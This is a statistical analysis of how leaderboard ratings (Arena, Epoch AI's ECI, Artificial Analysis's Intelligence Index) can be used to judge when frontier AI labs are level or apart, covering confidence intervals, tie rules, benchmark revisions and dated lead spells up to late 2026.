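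Overlap is also a poor test of whether two ratings differ, because the margin of error on a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate margins. If the errors are independent, the margin on the difference between Google and Meta is about 15 points (the square root of 13² + 8²), which is less than the 17-point gap. So if these are 95 percent intervals, as in the example that accompanies the public code, the difference is statistically significant under a standard test, even though the two models count as tied under the overlap rule.

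Changes in Arena's methods also affect the width of the intervals. In July 2025 Arena began giving less weight to votes on frequently shown models, which widened the intervals and, Arena said at the time, would produce more ties. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats that it had converted into two-model contests, and the extra votes narrowed the intervals. If parity periods are defined by overlapping intervals, labs could therefore appear to draw level in 2025 and move apart in 2026 solely because of these changes.

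Vote counts also differ between companies. Singh and colleagues found that some Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's contests in early 2025, while the highest figure for Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3 percent. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to give users a better experience. More votes make a model's rating more precise, so a real gap between it and a rival becomes statistically significant sooner.

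A fixed win-rate threshold avoids these problems. A win rate p corresponds to a rating gap of 400 × log10(p/(1 − p)), so a threshold of 52 percent allows a gap of 14 points, 53 percent allows 21 and 55 percent allows 35. Within one set of ratings, thresholds in points and in win rates are therefore equivalent. The win rate is easier to justify because a reader can judge whether winning 53 votes in 100 is a meaningful lead.

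The measured gap between two models also depends on how ties are counted. Suppose that out of 100 votes A wins 30, B wins 26 and 44 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win for both models, A has a win rate of 52 percent and a lead of 14 rating points. If ties don't count, A has a win rate of 54 percent and a lead of 25 points. A threshold of 20 points would class the models as level in the first case but not in the second. An analyst therefore has to say how the ratings handle ties, whether the threshold is in points or percent.

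Arena's list of 22 November 2026 draws on 9.24 million votes and covers 427 models. Google's best model had 1,527 points, Meta's 1,512 and Anthropic's 1,507. That gives Google an expected win rate of 52.2 percent against Meta and 52.9 percent against Anthropic. Neither OpenAI nor xAI had a model above 1,493, so both were at least 34 points behind Google. Meta had been 168 points behind the leader in March, so a study that fixed its list of frontier labs then could have left out the company that was second in November.

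| Threshold | Labs level with Anthropic in March 2026 | Labs level with Google in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% win rate (14 points) | xAI, Google | None |
| 53% win rate (21 points) | xAI, Google | Meta, Anthropic |
| 25 points (53.6% win rate) | xAI, Google, OpenAI | Meta, Anthropic |

One percentage point decides whether there was parity at the top in November, and the data may not be precise enough for such a fine distinction. In an undated Arena list, which can be placed in September 2026 from the models on it, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was 7 points ahead of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. On 22 November, Gemini was 5 points ahead in a comparison of entries with the same names and settings. The gap had moved by 12 points although each entry still stood for the same model. A threshold much below 12 points will register changes in the votes as changes in the labs' relative positions.

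Confidence intervals are best used alongside a fixed threshold. If the whole interval for a gap is inside the threshold, the labs are level. If the whole interval is outside, they are apart. Otherwise, the result is undecided. On the list without ties, the gap between Google and Meta is 17 ± 15 points, or 2 to 32, so the result would be undecided at a threshold of 21 points. Under this rule, more votes can settle an undecided case, and labs can't be counted as level just because there are too few votes.

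### Crowding and parity

Raman, Fang and Chen's study provides the most detailed record of how Arena's gaps have changed. It covers 422 models from 59 organizations between March 2024 and September 2026, using eight Arena categories that were available throughout: coding, mathematics, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, multi-turn conversations, and English.

The 53 percent fall in the gap to the tenth-ranked model between July 2024 and September 2026 is an average over these categories. The gap to the 20th model shrank by 61 percent and the gap to the 50th by 66 percent. These percentages are meaningful, unlike the 2.7 percent lead, because a gap has a true zero. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave all three unchanged.

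Raman and colleagues' counts are strong evidence of crowding, meaning that more models are near the top, but not that the top two labs are level. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold, while the number within 200 points grew only 1.4-fold, so the growth was concentrated near the front. But a leader should win 64 percent of votes against a model 100 points behind, and under the 100-point threshold OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all counted as close to Anthropic in March 2026.

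Crowding and parity can move in opposite directions. Stanford HAI reported that the top 15 models on the text leaderboard spanned about 46 points in early 2026, and by 22 November the spread had narrowed to 34. Over roughly the same period, the gap between the top two labs grew from 8 points to 15. That increase is small, about one percentage point of win rate, and could be partly noise. Still, a study that measured the spread of the top 15 would find the race closer in November, while one that measured the gap between the top two labs would find it closer in March.

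Crowding also makes rank a poor measure of distance. Since November 2025, Arena has published a "rank spread" for each model, which gives the best and worst ranks consistent with all models' confidence intervals. OpenAI's best model on the list without ties has a rating of 1,500 ± 5 and a rank spread from 12th to 31st. A lab could drop ten places even if its rating changed by no more than the margin of error.

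Raman and colleagues compared the ratings with usage on OpenRouter. Their data cover 408 models over 620 days, from January 2025 to September 2026. They measured usage in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. They could match 213 of the models to Arena entries, and these accounted for 71 percent of all tokens.

Models within 150 points of the Arena leader accounted for 70 percent of usage. That is probably an underestimate, because Raman and colleagues counted all usage they could not match to an Arena rating as more than 150 points behind. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of models in use rose 2.4-fold and the effective number of developers rose 2.7-fold. So buyers spread their usage over more companies while more companies came close to the leader.

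A band of 150 points is very wide, however, since the leader should win about 70 percent of votes against a model 150 points below it. The result shows that people mostly used reasonably strong models, but it provides little evidence about whether the top two labs were level. OpenRouter also handles only part of the market, and some of its traffic comes from software that chooses the model automatically.

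### Catching up and lasting strengths

Raman and colleagues also found that developers tended to improve more in categories where they were further behind. They studied 106 occasions when one of 12 developers replaced its highest-rated model with a new one, and compared the improvement in each category with the old model's gap to the best rival. A gap that was 10 points larger went with 4.8 points more improvement (coefficient 0.48, standard error 0.117), after allowing for each developer's usual improvement in that category and the average improvement across developers in that quarter.

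Chance variation in the votes could explain part of such a result. If it makes the old model's rating too low, both the gap and the improvement that follows will look too large. Raman and colleagues corrected for this, which lowered the coefficient only from 0.487 to 0.480. They also split 116,257 votes into random halves and compared the two sets of ratings, where any apparent catching up had to be noise, and found a false coefficient of about 0.10. Real catching up therefore seems to account for most of the result. The coefficient was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

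The size of the effect is less certain. It was 0.46 for 2025 releases, 0.85 for 2026 releases, and 0.95 when Raman and colleagues compared only categories within the same release.

The coefficient of 0.48 is not the share of a rival's lead that a lab closes with each release, because the leader may also improve in the meantime and the regression sets aside each developer's lasting tendencies. It also does not show that labs respond to rivals. A gap can be large because a lab's own model is weak or because a rival's is strong, so Raman and colleagues separated the two. Developers made up ground where their own previous model had been weak, but the best rival's rating had no detectable effect on the new model's rating (−0.078, standard error 0.116).

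This matters for race models, which depend on labs reacting to one another. In Raman and colleagues' theory, developers divide their investment among capabilities to win as many comparisons as possible. Performance levels converge if returns to investment diminish and developers improve most where they trail. The data fit both this theory and one in which each lab fixes its own worst problems. Raman and colleagues say their data can't identify the mechanism.

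Labs that have caught up overall still have different strengths. To isolate these, Raman and colleagues removed each developer's overall rating and the average difficulty of each category. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 stayed on the same side of average in all 11 calendar quarters in the data. If each quarter were an independent coin toss, the expected number would be less than one. The quarters aren't independent, because a lab's best model can stay in place for months, but 29 is still a large number. For example, Anthropic was consistently weaker in English than its overall rating would suggest, and Cohere was consistently stronger in creative writing.

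Google's and Meta's models were both relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's were both relatively strong in instruction following and longer queries. These specialties grew and then shrank over the period. Across all pairs of developers, however, the profiles of strengths and weaknesses were about as similar as expected by chance.

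Differences like these can produce parity in the overall rating between labs that are unequal at every task. Suppose one lab is 100 points ahead in coding and 100 points behind in writing. If half the votes concern each, it will win 50 percent overall and the gap will be zero. If 70 percent of the votes concern coding, it will win 56 percent, which corresponds to a gap of 39 points. That gap is as large as the one between the United States and China in March 2026, and it results entirely from the mix of questions users asked.

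The mix of questions on Arena changes over time. The converted chats it began counting in May 2026 contain more coding, harder prompts and longer queries than its other contests. A researcher can check whether a change in the overall gap is real by looking for it in the separate categories, where a change in the mix has less effect.

### Private testing

*The Leaderboard Illusion* questions whether the ratings are fair. Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million contests and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they disclose this. They found that some companies tested many versions of a model privately on Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4, or 43 including those on the image-understanding leaderboard. Google tested 10 on the main leaderboard.

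Choosing the best of many results raises a rating even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest score is likely to have been raised by chance. Singh and colleagues showed this effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,097 and 1,059.

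Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because this noise lets a lab get a higher score by submitting several copies and keeping the best.

The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported the result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions differed. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes came in.

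A rough calculation supports Arena's figure for pure luck. A margin of ± 13 points, typical for a model with about 3,000 votes, implies a standard error of 6.6 points. The highest of 50 equally good versions will score on average 2.25 standard errors, or about 15 points, too high. With 27 versions, the average excess is about 13 points. Larger gains require versions that differ in how much users like them. In that case, part of the best version's higher rating is deserved, provided that the company releases that version.

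Meta's leaderboard result for Llama 4 came from a different version than the one it released to the public, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in 2025. A gap calculated from that rating would have been based on a model that customers could not use.

Even Arena's lower estimate, eleven points, is larger than the gap between the top two labs in March 2026 and is most of the gap that a 52 percent threshold allows. An effect of that size can also change which lab leads. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. Singh and colleagues argue that one company is unlikely to top the board twice in a week unless it is testing several versions at once. If that is right, some of the apparent closeness between Google and OpenAI came from how the two labs used Arena.

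Arena denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed and that it had published its policy in March 2024. But since September 2025 it has marked a rating as "preliminary" if the model was tested anonymously before release, until enough people have voted on the public version. Researchers can wait until the mark disappears before using a rating, but this leaves them without a reliable rating for the first weeks after a release, when rivals may be deciding how to respond.

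Singh and colleagues also argue that access to Arena's data helps companies tune their models to Arena's users. They estimate that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 percent. In their experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 percent raised its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5 to 49.9 percent.

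Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The experiment makes it plausible that some of a lab's rating reflects familiarity with Arena's questions. It can't show how much that familiarity contributes to any particular gap between frontier labs, since they all have access to a lot of the data.

### Length and formatting

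People may also vote for an answer because of how it looks. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that then ran Arena, introduced "style control" to separate the effects of style and substance (LMSYS, 2024). The method adds each answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists to the Bradley-Terry model. If longer answers tend to win whichever model writes them, the method excludes that advantage from the models' ratings.

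The adjustment can remove too much. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information, and a model that gives detail when it helps would then lose credit for a real strength. Neither rating is simply correct, since the unadjusted one is closer to what users chose and the adjusted one is probably closer to capability.

Stanford HAI's March 2026 figures come from ratings with style control on. The 53 percent for Anthropic against OpenAI therefore estimates how often Anthropic would win if the answers were similar in length and formatting, and its actual share of votes may have been different. If a series switched between ratings with and without style control, a gap of a few points could open or close on the day of the switch.

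## Closeness in combined benchmark scores and in months

Benchmarks have right answers, so they can distinguish two labs whose models users like equally well. But if a single benchmark is so easy that both models get nearly everything right, or so hard that both get nearly everything wrong, their scores will be close however different the models are.

### Ceilings and floors

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the relation between capability and score with an S-shaped curve:

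score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. The slope, α, sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. It is steep if the benchmark's tasks are about equally hard and shallow if they range from easy to very hard.

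Suppose two models are 5 units of capability apart and take three benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.2.

| Benchmark | Weaker model | Stronger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 20 units below the weaker model) | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| Matched (difficulty midway between the models) | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Hard (difficulty 20 units above the stronger model) | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points |

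With a threshold of two percentage points, the models are at parity on the easy and hard benchmarks and far apart on the matched one.

CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, is a real example. Seven frontier models solved 30 of the questions on every attempt, so Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now counts only the other 40. On those, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 72 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 61 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If both models also solve all 30 easier questions, they score 84 and 78 percent on the full set, and the gap shrinks from 11 points to 6.

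Benchmarks quickly become too easy. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that frontier models now score above 88 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test that labs once used to compare their best models. The usable range of scores can also be narrower than 0 to 100 percent, because faulty questions lower the ceiling and guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gives a score of about 25 percent.

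### How the ECI combines benchmarks

Combining benchmarks of different difficulty avoids this problem if enough models have been tested on more than one of them. If model A has been tested only on an easy benchmark and model B only on a hard one, the scores of a third model tested on both show how the two benchmarks compare.

Ho and colleagues extended this idea to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They searched for the set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the curve's predictions closest to the actual scores. They didn't use release dates or computing power in the calculation, so the steady rise in capability they found is not built into the method.

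The ECI uses the same method with updated data. Epoch AI fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 because the equation leaves the scale undetermined. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues instead fixed the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, WinoGrande. The two models are 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so one unit on that scale equals about 24 ECI points.

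On the original scale, the best models' scores rose by 0.55 units (about 13 ECI points) a year. The top ten models were within about 0.2 units (5 ECI points) of each other. Ho and colleagues concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were certainly within a year of each other and probably within a few months.

An analyst can relate ECI points to a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete at a given success rate. The research organization METR estimates these time horizons. When the ECI launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. By that rule, a lab one point ahead can handle tasks about 15 percent longer than its rival can. This conversion gives a reason to prefer one threshold to another, though the relation may have changed since.

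The ECI's main simplification is giving each model a single capability score. Ho and colleagues checked this by comparing predicted and actual benchmark scores. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

Epoch AI therefore also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In autumn 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. If a gap of up to two points counts as parity, the two labs were level overall, but Anthropic was ahead in software engineering.

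### Margins of error

Epoch AI calculates its intervals with a method called the bootstrap. It draws a new set of benchmark scores at random from the existing ones, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the whole index from that set. It repeats both steps many times and records how much each model's score varies.

As on Arena, overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two models are level. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 data, GPT-5.5 scores 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The intervals overlap by almost four points, although the scores are nearly seven points apart.

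Most of the leading models have similarly lopsided intervals, extending about three points below the score and eight points above it. This suggests that much of the error is shared. If one random draw stretches the top of the scale, it raises all the leading models together and leaves their order unchanged. When Epoch AI measures lags, it removes this shared error by counting how often one model beats the other within the same draw. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, has since replaced the ECI's statistical method with one that gives better-justified margins of error and allows direct comparisons between models.

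The intervals do not cover every kind of error. Labs can tune their models to well-known benchmarks, and some scores come from the developers, who may report only their best results. Epoch AI reduces the problem of selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

### Three ways to date a lag

To see how much the rule for matching models affects a lag, take Anthropic as the follower and OpenAI as the leader on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. In the data behind Epoch AI's study of the pace of progress, that model scored 149.93. OpenAI's releases over the previous months were:

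| OpenAI model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 146.76 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 148.75 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.33 |

The leader's last model to score below the follower's was o3-pro, which gives a lag of 167 days, or 5.5 months. This rule tends to overstate the lag, because Anthropic's model had beaten o3-pro by more than a point.

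Counting from the release of GPT-5, the leader's first model to score above Anthropic's, gives a lag of 109 days, or 3.6 months. This rule tends to understate the lag, because Anthropic had not quite reached GPT-5's level. The true lag probably lies between the two estimates, which are far apart when the leader releases models rarely or in large jumps.

Fitted trend lines give a lag in months without matching individual models. From September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, to 24 November 2025, straight lines fitted to each lab's record-setting models rise by 13.2 points a year for OpenAI and 12.8 for Anthropic. Anthropic's line reached 149.1 on the last day. OpenAI's line had passed that level about 128 days earlier, so Anthropic's lag was 4.2 months.

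Trend lines also smooth over events that the labs could see. They put OpenAI 4.6 points ahead on 24 November, when its best released model was only 0.4 points ahead. The two figures differ because OpenAI's scores had hardly risen since August. Trend lines suit a study of the labs' underlying pace, but a study of how Anthropic reacted to OpenAI should use the models that were available at the time.

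A lag measured by matching models can also depend on tiny differences in score. Opus 4.5 scored 0.07 points below GPT-5. If it had scored a tenth of a point more, it would have lagged the last model below it by 109 days and the first model above it by 48 days.

Treating small differences as ties reduces this sensitivity but can remove the lag. Under the one-point tie rule that Epoch AI used to compare American and Chinese models, Opus 4.5 tied with GPT-5 Pro, OpenAI's best model at the time, so Anthropic's lag was zero. It would have stayed at zero until 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 with a score of 152.03.

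Depending on the method, the same two labs on the same day were 5.5, 4.2, 3.6 or zero months apart. If the threshold for parity is four months, only the last two methods put them at parity.

### Why eight points became four months

Epoch AI's averages for open-weight models in early 2026 were a gap of 8 points and a lag of four months. These figures don't fit its own estimate that the best score has risen by about 15.5 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes just over six months.

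Uncertainty about the trend is not enough to explain the difference. The 90 percent interval for the rate is 13 to 18 points a year, so 8 points correspond to between 5.3 and 7.4 months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI counts ties. It measured the gap in points by subtracting one score from the other. To measure the lag, it found, for each day in the period, the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's open model. An open model counted as level with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the bootstrap draws, so it could be several points behind and still qualify.

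Epoch AI says that requiring the open model to have a strictly higher score would raise the lag from four months to six. This agrees with the calculation from the trend. The published lag includes a generous allowance for error, but the gap published with it includes none.

The measured lag for Kimi K2.6 can depend heavily on the rule. Moonshot released the model on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored higher, so a strict comparison gives a lag of at least 153 days. But Gemini 3 Pro was only 1.9 points ahead, and GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December, was ahead by 2.6. If the bootstrap counts both as ties, the first clearly better models are those released on 5 February 2026, and the lag falls to 74 days.

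Both rules are valid. The strict one dates the follower's best-estimate position, while the lenient one shows how far behind we can be confident it is. A lenient rule always yields more parity, and increasingly so as scores get noisier. The strict rule is the safer default for dating parity periods because worse data don't make the follower look closer to the leader.

The earlier version of the study has the same mismatch. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months and an average gap of 7 points since January 2023. That version also counted statistically insignificant differences as ties. For example, it treated DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126.

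Epoch AI describes the later four-month figure as slightly larger than the earlier one, but the change may not be real. The 90 percent interval for the earlier lag ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. The two studies also averaged the lag differently. The earlier study averaged over capability levels, so it mostly measured how long followers took to match each level. The later one averaged over days, so it also counted the time between a follower's releases, when its lag grows.

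### A lag that ran from four to 14 months

An average lag can differ greatly from the lag in any particular month. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

The maximum lag comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model matched it until DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024, and until then the lag grew by a day each day, however much Chinese models improved.

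The minimum lag between Chinese and American models depends on the rule used to match them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, with a score of 139.3. The best American models around that score were OpenAI's o1-mini, at 136.4, released on 12 September 2024, and o1, at 142.3, released on 17 December. Matching R1 to o1-mini gives a lag of 130 days, or just over four months, in line with Epoch AI's minimum, while matching it to o1 gives 34 days.

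By December 2025 the lag had grown again. No Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. Applying the seven-month average to every date would understate the lag in early 2024 by half and overstate the lag in January 2025, when American labs were reacting to R1.

Converting points into months requires the same caution. Epoch AI's best estimate is that progress sped up in April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, but the 90 percent interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. An 8-point gap in late 2023 could represent almost a year of progress at the slower rate or about half a year at the faster one.

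### How changing the tests changes the gap

Artificial Analysis's combined score, the Intelligence Index, is a weighted average of test results rather than a fitted scale like the ECI, so the company has to replace tests when they become too easy for models. It did so several times in 2026, and some gaps between models' scores changed as a result, although the models stayed the same.

In the first revision of the summer, on 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, an instruction-following test that no longer separated the best models, and gave more weight to tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. A Chinese site's copy of the ranking, lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), still shows scores from just before the change.

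| Model | Version 4.0 (31 May) | Version 4.1 (16 June) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 61 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 60 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 57 | 46 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 54 | 43 |

OpenAI's model stayed one point behind Anthropic's. Google's went from four points behind to ten, and Moonshot's from seven to thirteen. With a threshold of five points, Google's model dropped out of parity over two weeks, even though the model itself did not change.

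On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from its combined score because models had saturated it. It also doubled the weight of private tests to 40 percent. Labs can't tune their models to questions they haven't seen, so private tests are a better guide to general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then ranked first and GPT-6 Astra second.

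Version 5, on 27 October, was the largest revision. It raised the private share to 60 percent and widened the gap between the best model and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. It also changed the order at the top. Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Fable 5.1 fell behind the OpenAI model it had led in September.

Most of the 12-point gap comes from four tests that were new or revised in version 5 and make up half of the index. The follower was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis counted as open although Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

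| Test | Weight | Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 15% | 46% | 28% at most | at least 2.7 points |
| CritPt (physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 points |

These contributions total at least 11 of the 12 points. The two models scored nearly the same on the other half of the index, which includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score of any model.

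The gap may be wider because open-weight developers tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks, as Epoch AI also suspects. But of the four tests in the table, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists only FrontierCode and CritPt as private. The two public tests account for almost 7 of the 12 points, so tuning to public benchmarks can't fully explain the gap. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index and may have revealed a difference that easier tests had made look smaller. HLE-Diamond was a refined version of a test already in the index.

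The 12-point figure also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as open. Among models whose weights people could download, the best scored 32 points, 26 behind the leader. An analyst could report the gap as 3, 12 or 26 points without any change in the models' performance.

Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis index can't be compared as a single series. Version 4.0 cut the top score from 73 to 50 in January, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. The top score was 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 58 in October. Combining these scores would make AI appear to get worse twice in a year. Raschka (2026), who maintains a gallery of AI models, stores the date of each set of scores and checks the index version before updating them. For comparisons over time, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress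 Index with one continuous scale.

The settings used to run a model can matter more than the tests. On version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, which cost $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, which cost $10.04. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at its highest setting, for $1.27 per task. Anthropic was therefore three points ahead of that model if cost is ignored, but OpenAI was twenty points ahead at roughly a dollar per task. Artificial Analysis and most other sources publish the comparison that ignores cost, which suits a study of the highest capability each lab can offer. The comparison at similar cost is closer to what many customers see.

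### The leaders in November 2026

By mid-November both leading labs had released new models. Four measures from the second half of the month differ on which lab was ahead and by how much.

| Measure | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 65 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI), 62 |
| ECI, November | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places | |
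| GDPx, 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | |
| Arena text leaderboard, 22 November | Google, 1,527 | Meta, 1,512 |

Voss gives the Intelligence Index score for Fable 5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra five points above its predecessor's 57, at about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was third with 60. These scores are rounded, so the true gap between the top two could be anywhere from about two to four points. Opus 5.5 scored 59, one point higher than in October, although the index was still on version 5. A one-point threshold on this index would be too small.

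*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models top Epoch AI's ECI. GDPx, a newer benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but calls it bad at software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor had the same relative weakness on the ECI.

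Anthropic and OpenAI were the top two labs on all three benchmark-based measures. Arena's voters ranked Google and Meta as the top two and had no OpenAI model in the top fifteen. A study of parity between the top two labs would therefore compare different companies depending on whether it used benchmark scores or votes.

Two benchmark measures can also give different results for the same pair of labs. In late November 2025, OpenAI was 0.4 points ahead of Anthropic on the ECI. In METR's estimates, as Epoch AI reproduces them, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 289 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 162 minutes. By the rule that five ECI points double the time horizon, Anthropic's lead was equivalent to about four points. The margins of error are wide, from 109 to 1,225 minutes for Opus 4.5 and from 75 to 348 for the OpenAI model, so the time horizons can't establish that Anthropic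 was ahead. With a threshold of two ECI points, though, the best estimates put the labs at parity on the ECI but not on time horizon.

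## Turning a series of gaps into dated periods

To measure how long two labs have been close, an analyst has to follow the gap between them from release to release and decide when each parity period starts and stops. Epoch AI's lead-spell study is a useful starting point because the table behind it gives scores and release dates for most major models since 2023.

### Lead spells for models and for labs

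In Epoch AI's study, the longest leads after GPT-4's 352 days are 98 days for OpenAI's o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Epoch AI's table contains 15 later leads that had ended by June 2026. Their median length is 49 days, which matches the published figure of about seven weeks. According to the study's text, there were 17 leaders after GPT-4, but the scores in the table show only 16. The seventeenth is probably Claude Fable 5, which Epoch AI had ranked first in June.

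Joining consecutive leads by the same company gives a different picture.

| Lab in first place | From | Models | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 352 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 40 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 72 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini, o1 | 194 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
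| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 216 |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 180 by 9 June 2026 |

The leading model changed 16 times after GPT-4, but the leading lab changed only eight times. No later model led for as long as 100 days, while OpenAI led for 194 days and then for 216. OpenAI led on 80 percent of the days between GPT-4's loss of the lead and 9 June 2026.

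The number of lead changes also depends on how large an improvement must be to count. Epoch AI notes that several leads would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant changes. If a model must instead beat the leader by at least one point, GPT-4 Turbo, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro never take the lead, while o3 leads for 113 days and GPT-5 for 103. The median finished lead rises from 49 to 65 days.

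Even the lab-level spells don't show when the race was close. During OpenAI's 194 days in front, its lead over the nearest rival ranged from 7.6 points, when it released o1, to 0.9 points, after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Treating the whole spell as one competitive situation would group a clear lead with a near tie.

### Counting days at parity

The gap between the top two labs changes only when a release raises either lab's best score or moves a new lab into the top two. That happened on nine dates between 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, and 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

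| From | Release | Leader | Second lab | Gap | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI, 150.00 | xAI, 147.10 | 2.90 | 61 |
| 7 October | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI, 150.48 | xAI, 147.10 | 3.38 | 42 |
| 18 November | Gemini 3 Pro | Google, 153.43 | OpenAI, 150.48 | 2.95 | 23 |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI, 154.72 | Google, 153.43 | 1.29 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenAI, 155.85 | Anthropic, 155.55 | 0.30 | 28 |
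| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI, 157.91 | Anthropic, 155.55 | 2.36 | 42 |
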